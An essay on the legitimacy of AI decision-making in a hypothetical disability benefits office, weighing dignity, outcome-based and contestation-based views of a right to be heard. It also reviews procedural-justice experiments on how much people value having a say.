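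When people disagree about what makes an outcome good, they need a procedure for choosing a standard, and it seems circular to justify that procedure by its good outcomes. The political philosopher Valentini thinks the force of this objection depends on whether reasonable disagreement about justice is thin or deep. If it is thin, democracy has instrumental value at most, but if it is deep, as Valentini believes it often is in real politics, justice itself requires democracy.

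Instrumentalists can answer that people disagree about procedures too. Some would put the desk-work rule to a majority vote, while others would leave it to doctors or give disabled people a larger say. If disagreement rules out judging decisions by their outcomes, it should also rule out judging them by whether the procedure was fair. This reply is reasonable, but it shows only that both sides have the problem.

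According to Bennett's "impartial instrumentalism" (*Democracy and its relationship with the market*, 2017), a political system is justified by its tendency to make good decisions, judged without favouring one conception of justice over another. In practice, this means preferring systems that make decision-makers better informed and more morally motivated. That is a reason to consult disabled people about the rules, since they know things about living with a bad back that the rule-makers may not.

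Another answer is to divide the work between people and AI. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a democratic republic where human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens who disagree about disability benefits could contest the issue in elections, and the AI would then only need to apply the winning rule accurately.

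This works as far as the legislature has settled the standard. If the law leaves open what counts as desk work, and the office decides that privately and then reports a low error rate, it is measuring its errors against a standard it set itself. The objection from disagreement is strong against that arrangement, but like the argument from equality, it supports giving people a say over the rules much more than it supports giving the roofer a hearing.

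## The case that a right to challenge is enough

A third position is that the benefits office may decide all 100,000 claims without hearing from anyone first, as long as everyone it refuses can challenge the refusal and have their claim genuinely reconsidered. People accept tax bills on roughly these terms.

Abiri calls a genuine reconsideration "a credible second look". It needs a channel that people can find and use, an impartial reviewer, and remedies that correct mistakes. The office could not just run the same AI on the same file, because it would probably get the same answer. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) raises this worry about review by algorithm.

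### Power that has to answer

The philosopher Philip Pettit's political theory supports this position. The republican tradition, to which he belongs, holds that people are unfree when someone has uncontrolled power over them, even if that power is never abused. Pettit (2026) notes in *Domination and Subordination* that this complaint goes back to ancient Rome. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to algorithms and the companies behind them, and concludes that people's freedom depends on institutions that can hold both to account.

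In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) compares citizens to the authors and editors of a newspaper. In elections, the people as a whole act as the laws' author. But a majority or a well-connected elite can still use government for its own ends, so individuals and groups also need to act as editors. If they think a decision doesn't serve the common interest, they must be able to challenge it "with some prospect of success". They can do so through courts, tribunals and ombudsmen.

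Editors influence even the articles they don't change, because writers anticipate their reactions. Pettit thinks the possibility of a challenge restrains government in the same way, so a right to challenge can protect people who never use it. The prospect of an appeal could make the people who build and run the benefits office's AI more careful, even if it doesn't affect the AI itself. This is especially so if reversals cost them money, as they cost Medicare's contractors.

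A right to challenge can work only if people share some reasons for judging what government does. They also need to know what it is doing and how it justifies its actions, and to trust the body that hears their challenges.

Pettit does not think challenge is enough, since he also wants elections. His theory would support the benefits office only if a legislature, or someone it had authorised, made the office's rules. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that the legitimacy of algorithmic government depends on whether the governed have authorised it, not on procedural safeguards. Alfrink et al. use "contestable AI" more broadly, for systems open to human intervention during design as well as after a decision. Contestability in that sense would include something like consultation on the rules.

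### What the office owes a claimant

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. Some of the duties concern evidence, including whether it is accurate, whether the decision-maker ignores available evidence, and whether some evidence would be morally wrong to use. Others are practical and concern matters such as the rule for turning evidence into a decision.

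These duties suggest how the office could wrong someone even when it was right to refuse them. If the AI skipped the roofer's scan and still reached the correct answer, the roofer arguably got less consideration than the office owed. Grant and colleagues use their argument against opaque systems, but extending it to a right to challenge is a fairly small step, because the claimant is often best placed to notice that the office ignored something.

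Claimants also need to know what they are challenging. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue that explaining an algorithmic system is not enough to make it legitimate. According to Brandes's summary in *Record Sufficiency* (2026), they think the key requirements are that its decisions can be justified and challenged. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) develops the distinction between explaining and justifying. An explanation describes how the office reached a decision, while a justification gives reasons for accepting it.

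"The AI gave your back condition a low weight" is an explanation, and the roofer can do little with it. "The law treats anyone who can do desk work as able to work, and your records show that you can" is a justification, and the roofer can dispute the reading of either the law or the records. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise argue that people who want to challenge a decision gain more from understanding why it is supposed to be correct than from seeing how the algorithm works.

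In practice, organisations often don't explain why a rule applies to a particular case. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, the platform gave no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule.

A good justification may not be enough if the person can't contest the decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her because of a short credit history and high debts. She understands the decision but has no access to the evidence she would need to contest it. The paper bases her claim to that evidence on procedural fairness, not on better outcomes.

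In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) argue that challenges have instrumental value because they correct errors, and non-instrumental value because they respect people's dignity. If dignity is the main reason for allowing challenges, the view that a right to challenge is enough is close to Waldron's, and the two differ mostly about when the office has to listen. The argument from error is more distinctive, and it should also interest people who care only about outcomes.

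### Errors that nobody reports

If good outcomes justify the AI's authority, the office has to know that its outcomes are good. But some mistakes are visible only to the people who suffer them. If those people have no way to report a mistake and get it investigated, the office may never find out. A real office's estimate of its error rate would leave out any mistakes the office couldn't detect.

Suppose 300 of the claimants have a rare illness that comes and goes. Their medical records come mostly from days when they were well enough to travel to a clinic, so the records make them look healthier than they are. The AI wrongly refuses 60 of them, or 20%, which is about 13 times the rate for claimants as a whole. But the office makes 2,000 errors in total, so correcting all 60 would reduce its overall error rate only from 2% to 1.94%.

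The office checks a random 1% of its decisions, or 1,000 files. Each of the 60 mistakes has a 99% chance of escaping the check, so the chance of catching at least one is:

**1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%**

The audit is therefore more likely than not to miss them all. It has only about a 12% chance of including two or more, and one would hardly suggest a pattern among the 20 or so errors the audit should contain.

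Complaints could do much better. If each of the 60 people independently had a 10% chance of complaining, the office would almost certainly hear from at least one of them, and from six on average. But if each had only a 1% chance, complaints would be no more useful than the audit. The argument therefore works only if people can tell that something has gone wrong and are willing to say so. The office would also have to distinguish their complaints from those of people it had correctly refused.

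### When an audit would do

Someone who thinks good outcomes are enough could reply that the office needs a better audit, which is partly right. If the office checked 1,000 refusals instead of 1,000 decisions of any kind, its chance of including at least one of the 60 mistakes would rise to about 87%. If it already suspected a problem with the illness, it could check 50 of those 300 files and expect to find ten mistakes. A second AI could recheck all 100,000 files, so no mistake would be left out of the check by chance.

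None of this helps if the mistake isn't visible in the file. An auditor or a second AI reading the same medical records will see the same good days. The auditors could phone a sample of refused claimants, but then they would be giving those people a say. They could also check a year later which claimants had held down a job, but by then the 60 would have gone a year without benefits.

So audits can be an answer to the argument when the evidence of a mistake is already in the records, the auditors don't miss the same things as the AI, and they check enough of the right files. Those conditions may hold for a system that calculates tax on known salaries. They are less likely to hold for disability claims, where much of the evidence is about how someone copes from day to day.

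The argument also doesn't show that every claimant has a right to reconsideration. It shows only that the office needs to hear from enough people to discover its mistakes, and the office might learn everything it needed to know from a few hundred well-chosen complaints. To show that the roofer has such a right too, defenders of this position have to rely on the earlier arguments about uncontrolled power or about what the office owes each claimant.

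### Too little or too much

Those who think the office should hear people before it decides can object that even a successful challenge may come too late, as it can for Medicare patients. The office could pay a provisional benefit during the challenge or reconsider claims within days. If it does neither, the right to challenge doesn't protect people from the most serious losses.

A right to challenge also leaves the work of finding errors to people who may be least able to do it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the affected person has to find the error, while the institution may prefer that nobody finds it. In one of their examples, a hiring system rejects a candidate and would still have done so if only their race or only their sex had been different, but it would have accepted a white man. The candidate would have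 to ask about both changes together to discover this. Huang and Grote therefore think a review should begin once someone shows a serious possibility of error, even if their evidence isn't enough to overturn the decision.

Even with a low threshold, some people are much more likely to challenge than others. Suppose 500 of the 1,500 people wrongly refused have a lawyer or a capable relative, and 60% of them challenge the refusal, compared with 30% of the other 1,000. Each group then makes 300 challenges. Of the 900 people who don't challenge, 700 have neither a lawyer nor a capable relative.

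Instrumentalists have the opposite worry, that the office would pay for unnecessary challenges. Suppose 2,400 people whom the AI correctly refused also challenge, making 3,000 challenges in total. If, as assumed earlier, each reconsideration costs $100 and the office corrects half of the mistakes it reconsiders, it would correct 300 mistakes for $300,000, or $1,000 each. Hearing all 30,000 refused claimants would correct 750 mistakes at $4,000 each. Hearing only those who challenge costs less per corrected mistake because people with good cases are more likely to challenge.

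But the 27,000 people who don't challenge still include 900 whom the AI wrongly refused. That is 3.3%, above the 2% at which a hearing becomes worthwhile, so an instrumentalist should want the office to hear them too. If the AI made half as many mistakes in each group, the figure would fall to about 1.7%, and hearings would be worthwhile only for the people who challenged. The instrumental case for relying on challenges alone is therefore strongest when the AI is very accurate and the people it wrongly refuses tend to challenge.

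A much more capable AI would create a different problem. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that Pettit's theory was not designed for a decision-maker that radically outperforms the people challenging it. The roofer would still know things about their own back that the AI didn't. But if the AI answered the roofer's objection with an argument no human reviewer could assess, it is unclear what control the challenge would give anyone.

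### Where the three positions part

These are moral positions, so no experiment can refute them outright. But each fits some attitudes better than others, and their defenders might expect different results from studies.

| Question | The office owes people a say whatever the outcome | Good outcomes are enough | A right to challenge is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a say that can't change the decision have value? | Yes, and people should value it even when they know it is powerless | No, and people should lose interest once they know this | Not much, and people should care mainly about a review that can reverse the decision |
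| How much does a say weigh against outcomes? | Enough for people to accept somewhat worse decisions in return for a hearing | Very little when people know how good the decisions are | Most when people can't tell whether a decision was right |
| Does this hold across cultures? | Broadly, though people may show respect in different ways | Only where people expect speaking up to help them | Wherever people worry about unchecked power |
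| Does it hold for accurate algorithms? | Yes, people should still want a say when errors are rare | Less and less as errors become rarer | Yes, unless people have another way to check the accuracy |
| Must the listener be human? | Yes if reciprocity is the reason, but not if dignity requires only a listener that responds to arguments | Only if humans correct more mistakes | Not necessarily, but the reviewer must be impartial and able to reverse the decision |
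| Do attitudes bear on normative legitimacy? | Not directly, since people can be wrong about what they are owed | Only through effects such as distress or refusal to cooperate | Partly, since challenges work only if people trust whoever hears them |

Some of these predictions are difficult to test separately. A claimant who values a hearing that supposedly can't change the decision may still hope it will, and an instrumentalist would say this hope explains the whole effect. To rule that out, an experiment has to let people speak only after the decision is final and make sure they know it is final.

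## Whether people value a say that cannot change the decision

In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) came close to running that experiment. To find out which of two theories better explains the voice effect, they let some students comment on a decision only after it was final, and told those students they had no influence over it.

### Control and standing

According to Thibaut and Walker's control theory, people want a say because it gives them indirect control over the result. They only have to believe that speaking might help, so the roofer could still want a hearing even if it would have ended in the same refusal.

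Lind and another psychologist, Tom Tyler, offered a different explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). Their group-value theory assumes that people care about their standing in the groups they belong to, such as a workplace or a country. They can rarely observe their standing directly, so they judge it partly by how the people in charge treat them. An official who asks for the roofer's side of the story treats the roofer as someone whose opinion counts, and the roofer can value that treatment whatever the official decides.

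On the group-value theory, people value a say when the listener seems to take it seriously, so they may not welcome every say that cannot change the decision. An official who invites the roofer to speak but answers emails throughout shows that the roofer's opinion counts for little. Evidence that people resent being ignored therefore fits both theories.

The theories were hard to tell apart in early studies. *Distributive and Procedural Justice* (Folger, 1977) describes an experiment in which boys did a task for pay that someone else divided unfairly. Some of the boys were allowed to say what they thought of the division. The effect of speaking depended on whether their pay then improved. A boy whose pay rose after he complained could easily conclude that complaining worked, as the control theory would predict.

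Tyler, Rasinski and Spodick (1985), in *Influence of Voice on Satisfaction with Leaders*, studied people who thought they had little power over a decision. Those who felt they had been able to put their case still rated the procedure as fairer and the leader more highly. This fits the group-value theory better, but people who see little chance of influencing a decision may still hope to influence it, and the 1990 experiment was designed to remove that hope.

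### A goal that was already final

Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave 179 male students a task and set a goal for how much work they should do. One group had no say about the goal. A second group could give their views, but only after the experimenter had announced the goal and told them they had no influence over it. A third group gave their views before the experimenter decided. The students then rated the fairness of the procedure on a 5-point scale and reported how much control they felt they had.

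| Procedure | Average fairness rating | Average sense of control |
|---|---|---|
| No voice | 2.43 | 1.68 |
| Voice after the decision | 3.15 | 2.52 |
| Voice before the decision | 3.70 | 3.26 |

Speaking after the decision could not change the goal, so the rise of 0.72 between the first two rows must be non-instrumental, meaning that it doesn't come from any real influence. Speaking before the decision added another 0.55, which looks like the extra value of possibly affecting the result. If so, people value both the chance to influence the decision and having a say regardless, and 57% of the total effect has nothing to do with influence.

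The students who spoke early also got the experimenter to cut their goal from 12 to 10. The 0.55 therefore combines the effect of having a chance to influence the decision with the pleasure of succeeding. A fairer comparison would include students who spoke early but didn't get their goal lowered.

A more serious problem with the 0.72 is that the students who spoke late may not have believed they had no influence. Although the experimenter had told them so, they reported much more control than the students who never spoke. That gap, 0.84, was even larger than the gap between speaking late and speaking early. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites earlier work by Shapiro and Brett showing that people who speak after a decision often think speaking may affect their outcome in some way.

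In the study by Lind and colleagues, the three procedures accounted for 19% of the variation in students' ratings of procedural fairness, but only 3% after the researchers adjusted for how much control students felt they had. Voice also made students think the goal itself was fairer, but that effect disappeared after the same adjustment.

On this evidence, an instrumentalist could reasonably attribute most of the voice effect to perceived control. The students felt they had some control, and once that feeling was accounted for, there was little left for respect to explain. *Testing a Model of Voice, Control, Procedural Justice, and Organizational Commitment* (Magner, Welker and Johnson, 1992) reported a similar result outside the laboratory, from a survey of 157 production workers about budgeting. Voice was linked to fairness through control, but the study could not confirm that workers also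 valued expressing their views for its own sake.

But the adjustment is informative only if feeling in control and feeling respected are separate, and they may not be. When someone in charge listens to you, you may feel more in control partly because you feel respected. Adjusting for felt control would then also remove some of the effect of respect.

A simple linear model shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that felt control has no effect on fairness ratings. Being heard makes students feel respected, which raises both their fairness ratings and their reported control. Suppose also that, among students who went through the same procedure, differences in felt respect account for four-fifths of the variation in reported control. Adjusting for reported control would then shrink the estimated effect of voice on fairness by four-fifths, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that control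 explained most of the effect.

The remaining 3% isn't reliable evidence for the group-value theory either. Questionnaires are an imperfect measure of how much control people feel they have, so some of that 3% could reflect a hope of influence that the questions didn't detect. The experiment shows that people rate a procedure as fairer when they can speak, even after being told it is too late to change the decision, but it can't establish why.

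### Hoping to win

We can split "control" into more specific beliefs. For example, people may like having a say because they think it will get them what they want. Hildreth and colleagues tested this by asking people what they thought their chances were after they had spoken but before they learned the result.

In their first study, 129 students had five minutes to list unusual uses for a cardboard box. A judge would rate how creative they were, and the top half would each win $5. The experimenter said that participants normally explain why their ideas are creative. Some students then did so, while the others were told to skip this part and write about their home town instead.

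Students who made their case were more confident of winning, although giving everyone a say could not improve everyone's chances, since only half of those present could win. People tend to forget that an advantage they have may also help their rivals. Students who had a say also rated the procedure as fairer, at 6.88 on an 8-point scale compared with 6.48 for those who did not.

Students' expectations of winning were almost unrelated to how fair they rated the procedure (the correlation was 0.035), which weakens the support that the earlier results gave the control theory. Hildreth and colleagues write in their abstract that raised expectations account for part of the voice effect on fairness, but they did not find this in any of their tests in either study.

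The second study, with 355 participants, also measured how valued people felt, for example by asking whether the experimenter cared about their well-being. It added a group who wrote about their home town and weren't told that others could explain their ideas.

| Procedure | Fairness | Feeling valued |
|---|---|---|
| Had a say | 6.58 | 5.63 |
| No say, and no mention of one | 6.28 | 5.49 |
| Told they would not get the usual say | 6.09 | 5.23 |

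Feeling valued helped explain why people with a say gave higher fairness ratings than those in the bottom row. Neither feeling valued nor expecting to win explained the difference between the top two rows. Respect may therefore matter most when people would otherwise be openly snubbed.

This is better evidence for the group-value theory than the 1990 experiment, but it also has weaknesses. Students' ratings of how valued they felt and how fair the process was were closely correlated (0.67), but they gave both in one sitting, so someone who liked the experimenter might have rated everything highly. The students also spoke before the judge had supposedly decided, so their say was not powerless.

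One version of the control theory is also still plausible. People might want a chance to influence a decision even if they don't expect to win, much as a defendant with a weak case still wants a lawyer. Hildreth and colleagues measured hopes of winning, while Lind and colleagues measured a sense of control, and only hopes of winning seem irrelevant to fairness.

### The procedure people expected

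The difference between the lower two rows of the table raises the question of what "no voice" means. The psychologist Kees van den Bos raised this question in *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About No-Voice Procedures?* (1999). Many experimenters had compared people who could speak with people who were explicitly refused the chance, so some of the resulting "voice effect" could be a reaction to the refusal. According to Hildreth and colleagues, van den Bos found that people who had no information about the procedure judged it more by whether the outcome seemed fair.

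Hildreth and colleagues found little difference in fairness ratings between people who were explicitly refused a say and people who were simply not offered one, although those who were refused felt significantly less valued. They suggest that participants had not expected a say in a creativity contest, so not having one mattered little to them unless someone pointed it out. Where people do expect a say, not offering one may be as bad as refusing it.

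Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke had already tested the role of expectations in *The Consistency Rule and the Voice Effect* (1996). People thought it fairer to get a say if they expected one or had no particular expectation, but not if the experimenters had led them to expect none. People seem to judge a procedure partly by whether it is the one they expected.

That could matter a lot for the benefits office. If the old officials used to interview claimants, the roofer may know people who had an interview, and an application form with no space to argue his case will look like a refusal to listen. In twenty years, claimants who have only dealt with the AI might not miss the interview at all. Instrumentalists could say that the demand for a hearing is just a habit, though Waldron's dignity argument doesn't depend on anyone demanding one.

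### Asking and then ignoring

The frustration effect occurs when having a voice leaves people angrier because they see that it is ignored or that the process is rigged. In *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity* (1979), Folger and colleagues found that voice could backfire when people learned that others also thought the result was unfair. These people had complained and others had agreed with them, so they had good reason to conclude that nobody had listened.

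Most of the studies so far rely on questionnaires. Corgnet and Hernán-González (2011), in *Don’t Ask Me If You Will Not Listen*, looked at what people did with real money. They put 186 students into pairs, with one acting as the manager and the other as the worker. The worker started with $18 and could give some of it to the manager, who received $2 for each dollar given.

Before this, both players picked their favourite of five rules for how much a transfer of a given size would cost the worker. The manager could pay a small fee ($1.50 in some sessions and 30 cents in others) to see which rule the worker wanted, and could then adopt or ignore it. Before deciding how much to transfer, the worker learned what the manager had done.

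| What the manager did | Pairs | Average transfer | Workers who transferred nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked and adopted the worker's rule | 21 | $4.57 | 0% |
| Did not ask | 49 | $3.37 | 31% |
| Asked and ignored the answer | 23 | $2.48 | 48% |

Managers who asked and then listened did best, but their workers also got the rule they wanted, so this difference combines the effect of being heard with the effect of getting one's way. Comparing the bottom two rows shows the effect of a say that changes nothing, because the manager's own rule applied in both cases. Workers gave about a quarter less to managers who asked and ignored them than to managers who never asked.

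That is consistent with the frustration effect, but the evidence is fairly weak. The difference in transfers was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), and the difference in the share who gave nothing was not significant (p = 0.16). Managers also chose whether to ask and whether to listen. They were more likely to adopt a rule that resembled their own, so the workers they ignored tended to be those who disagreed with them most. These workers might have been less generous anyway.

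The workers' written comments afterwards do support the idea that ignoring people causes resentment. Among workers whose managers consulted them, 77% described a positive reaction to being asked, but 75% of those whose managers then ignored their answer described a negative reaction to that. Managers mostly expected this reaction. Many kept their own rule because they thought it was better or fairer, and one explained that the worker's rule "wasn't as good as mine".

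The manager could not send a reason, so an ignored worker had no way of knowing whether the manager had considered the suggestion carefully or barely looked at it. The roofer would be in a different position if told why the argument about a full working week had failed. The experiment can't show whether such an explanation would prevent the resentment.

A leader's confidence may also affect how people react. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* describes two laboratory experiments that varied how confident a leader was and whether people spoke before or after the leader's decision. Speaking afterwards led to more negative emotions and more willingness to withdraw than speaking beforehand, but only when the leader was highly confident. Perhaps people see little hope of changing a confident leader's mind once the decision is made. An office that advertised its AI's 2% error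 rate and invited comments only after closing each file might provoke the same reaction, though the experiments did not involve AI.

### Who hears it

Other economic experiments have used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers* (Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, 2017) summarises several of these studies.

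Xiao and Houser found in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior* (2005) that people accepted low offers more often when they could express themselves to the proposer. The offer had already been made, so speaking could not improve it, yet people gave up a chance to punish an unfair proposer. This is some of the best evidence that people value a say that cannot change the decision. It doesn't particularly support the group-value theory, however, because telling someone that they are greedy may be satisfying as a way to punish them without giving up the offer, whether or not they respect you.

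*How Does Voice Matter?* (Ong, Riyanto and Sheffrin, 2012) found that people who gave their opinion to the experimenter, who had no control over the offer, were willing to accept less, while people who gave it to the proposer beforehand insisted on more. The second group had asked for something from someone who could provide it, so they had a reason to feel ignored when the offer was low. Results were mixed in Rankin's *Communication in Ultimatum Games* (2003). Letting people make requests led to more rejections overall, but people who had made a request were less likely to reject an offer of a given size.

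In all these games, the person who ignores a request usually gains by it, as when a proposer makes a low offer and keeps the rest. The benefits office is supposed to be more like a judge, with no stake in the roofer's claim. Kleine and colleagues designed their experiment around a decision-maker who likewise has no stake in the outcome.

They put 264 participants into groups of three. Two members of each group earned €10 between them by counting zeros on a screen. One did three times as much work as the other, at a higher rate of pay, and so produced €9 of the total. The third member received a flat fee of €5 and had to divide the €10 fairly between the two workers. People could reasonably disagree about the fair split, because the harder worker could claim €9 based on money produced, €7.50 based on screens completed, or €5 if both workers should get the same.

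In some groups, the harder worker could first tell the decision-maker what division would be fair, either as a number alone or with a written message of up to 800 characters. In the other groups, nobody could send anything. The harder worker then received another €5 and could give any part of it to the decision-maker. Before learning how the decision-maker had divided the money, the harder worker stated how much they would give for each of 21 possible divisions.

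People gave an average of €0.52 without a say, €1.05 after sending a number, and €0.91 after sending a number with a message. Overall, having a say increased gifts by about 90%. People with a say gave more even for many divisions that left them with less than half of the money. The difference was no longer significant when they got less than a quarter, but having a say never made them less generous.

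Raised hopes can't explain this. Unlike the students in the creativity contest, people who had a say did not expect a better result than those who didn't, and they got a slightly worse one. But they felt they had more influence, rating it about 5 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 1.9 for people who could not send anything. This was reasonable, because the decision-maker read their opinion before deciding. Kleine and colleagues accept that people may simply have valued the chance to make a difference.

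In a further experiment, the gift went to a charity instead of the decision-maker, and having a say made no difference to its size. People seem to have been rewarding the person who had heard them, and were not just in a better mood. In the main experiment, people with a say had generally rated the procedure as fairer. In the charity version, fairness ratings did not differ, although the procedure for dividing the money was the same. These ratings may be more fragile than the older questionnaire studies suggest.

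The increase in gifts also came almost entirely from women. Men gave between €0.50 and €0.54 on average whether or not they had a say, while women gave €0.54 without one and €1.41 or €1.16 with one. Kleine and colleagues had not predicted this difference and are cautious about it. Lind, Kanfer and Earley found a clear voice effect among men, so this result doesn't show that men don't care about being heard. Men may care enough to say so on a questionnaire but not enough to give more money, or the difference may be due to chance.

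People who could write a message gave no more than those who could send only a number. Kleine and colleagues report a similar result from a later version of Corgnet and Hernán-González's experiment, where workers who could chat with the manager for three minutes behaved much like those who could only send a simple statement. If claimants react the same way, a comment box on the application form might improve their feelings about the office nearly as much as an hour-long hearing, although the hearing might bring out more evidence.

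These experiments also suggest that "a say that cannot change the decision" covers two different situations. In the 1990 experiment, the students who spoke late were commenting on a decision already made. A person with a weak case who speaks to an open-minded judge won't change the result either, but nobody can be sure of that until the judge has listened. The roofer's hearing would have been like the second situation, as would hearings for most of the other 28,500 people whom the office correctly refused.

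The evidence that people value being heard is stronger in the second situation, where it doesn't depend on convincing anyone that their words are useless. The office also doesn't have to mislead people, which is a worry about any scheme to make claimants feel better by letting them talk. As long as a good enough argument would change the AI's decision, the office can truthfully tell every claimant that what they write might matter. If it invited statements only after closing the file, it would be relying on people to value a say they knew couldn't change the decision, and it would risk the resentment described by the ignored workers in Corgnet and Hernán-González's study.

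## How much a say weighs against the outcome

Lind, Kanfer and Earley showed that people rate a procedure as fairer when they can speak. This doesn't show whether speaking matters much to people who get what they want, or how much it consoles people who don't.

### Winners and losers

Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed research on 45 separate groups of people, including litigants, students and workers who had lost their jobs. They found that a fair procedure makes the most difference to people who get a bad result. This also means the result matters less to people who think the procedure was fair.

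Schaubroeck and colleagues (1994) studied a factory during a year-long pay freeze. Half of the participants attended workshops where they heard how managers had reached the decision and had tried to take employees' concerns into account. Trust in the company was unrelated to how much hardship the freeze caused participants who attended, but depended strongly on hardship for those who didn't.

Many of the studies concern other aspects of fairness, such as advance notice or a good explanation, but a few are about voice. Korsgaard and colleagues (1995) studied 109 managers working in 20 teams. Some team leaders took notes and rephrased what members had told them, while others showed no sign of paying attention. The leader then either followed the members' preferences or didn't. Visible listening increased members' commitment to the decision more when the decision went against them than when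 it went their way.

A fairer procedure may also raise winners' ratings less than losers' because winners already rate a less fair one near the top of the scale. In a mock trial run by LaTour (1978), participants who won under an unfair procedure gave an average rating of 8.83 out of 9 on one question. Brockner and Wiesenfeld checked for this ceiling effect and found that winners' ratings were rarely so high. On another of LaTour's questions, the same winners averaged only 5.25, and fairness still affected winners' ratings less than losers'.

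The review is better evidence that the pattern exists than of its size. Brockner and Wiesenfeld calculated no average effect because the studies measured such different things. Their main table lists only studies in which procedure and outcome interacted in some way, and a footnote names several that found no interaction or the opposite one. The gift experiment by Kleine and colleagues also fits the pattern poorly, since having a say made no clear difference to people who received less than a quarter of the money.

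Both theories of voice can explain the pattern. On the control theory, people expect a fair procedure to bring better results in future, so today's loss matters less to them. On the group-value theory, fair treatment reassures people about their standing even when the result is bad. The two theories should predict different reactions when someone expects to face a decision only once. If the roofer never plans to claim again, the prospect of a better result next time would matter little to him, but being treated with respect would still matter.

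In the benefits office, the 70,000 people who receive benefits probably lose little if nobody hears them. The 30,000 who are refused are likely to care much more, and even a perfectly accurate AI would reduce their number by only about 3%. If people value being heard for its own sake, and those who are refused value it most, greater accuracy would barely reduce the demand for hearings.

This is also a reason to offer hearings only on claims the AI is set to refuse. The office would hear most of the people who would mind being unheard, while holding 30,000 hearings instead of 100,000.

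But fair procedures can also have an unwelcome effect. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues found in later studies that the result affects people's self-esteem more when the procedure is fair, because people use its fairness to judge how responsible they were for the result. A careful hearing might therefore make the roofer think worse of himself, even if it also improves his opinion of the office.

### Accepting a decision you dislike

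Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, compared the effects of procedure and outcome. In 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high school students, they varied how an authority made a decision and recorded whether the decision matched what each participant wanted.

Eighteen of the experiments used written scenarios. In one, participants imagined that either expert officials or voters in a referendum would decide whether their municipality banned religious symbols in schools. The other nine used real money. The researchers gave school classes about $290 each, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a class celebration, and varied how the class made its decision. Afterwards, participants rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to "accept and comply with the decision".

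The table shows four of these experiments and a later check with a random sample of Swedish adults. An effect of 1 would move someone from the bottom of the rating scale to the top.

| What the researchers compared | Participants | Effect of procedure on perceived fairness | Effect of procedure on acceptance | Effect of getting one's way on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum or experts, on religious symbols | 312 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
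| Discussion or none, before experts decide | 118 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Discussion or none, before a class vote | 96 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Fair class vote or one the experimenter interferes with | 210 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Referendum or local council, on a begging ban | 1,001 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

In all 27 experiments, getting one's way had a larger effect on acceptance than the procedure did. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the effect as about twice as strong, but in their own figures the simple average across the experiments is 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure. The procedure had a statistically significant effect on acceptance in only seven experiments.

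Even with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's pattern, the procedure would matter less than the outcome to the people who lost. If half of the participants got what they wanted and the procedure made no difference to them, its effect on the losers would be twice the average, or about 0.09, which is still only about a quarter of the effect of the outcome.

Most of the experiments compared different kinds of decision-maker, though, and many gave people a vote, which is decision control rather than voice. Only the second and third rows of the table are about voice, and the students in those rows discussed the choice in class, which isn't quite the same as putting a case to whoever decides. When experts decided, discussion raised fairness ratings by about one point on the seven-point scale but had almost no effect on acceptance. With only 118 students, the estimate for acceptance is imprecise, and the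 true effect could plausibly be as high as 0.10, more than half the effect of getting one's way. The evidence that outcomes dominate is much stronger for referendums and councils than for voice.

Discussion had no clear effect on perceived fairness when the class was going to vote anyway. Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that voice adds little where people already have another way to take part. Claimants in the benefits office have no such alternative, so the experiment with expert decision-makers is closer to their situation.

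These were also all decisions about a whole group. Esaiasson and colleagues point out that most earlier research concerned decisions about individuals, and that procedures may matter less to people when a decision affects everyone. Their results therefore apply more to consulting people on the desk-work rule than to hearing the roofer's claim. They are discouraging for anyone who hopes consultation will persuade people to accept a rule they oppose.

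The Swedish participants cared a great deal about whether the outcome favoured them, which is different from whether it was a good outcome. The results therefore don't support the view that good outcomes are enough. The 28,500 people whom the office correctly refuses still get an unfavourable outcome. If they react like the Swedish participants, neither the AI's accuracy nor a hearing will do much to make them accept it.

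Another study led by Esaiasson, which combined a survey experiment with a real case, found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion. But this worked only when citizens believed the politicians had paid attention to them. People who disliked the policy, who might gain most from being heard, found that hard to believe. A reply that answers a refused claimant's particular argument would be better evidence of attention than a line thanking them for their comments.

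### Why surveys make procedures look stronger

Procedures appear to matter much more in surveys. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 183 studies of fairness, mostly about the workplace. The table gives some of its correlations, adjusted for measurement error.

| Attitude | Correlation with fairness of procedure | Correlation with fairness of result |
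|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the result | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Commitment to the organisation | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Trust | 0.61 | 0.57 |

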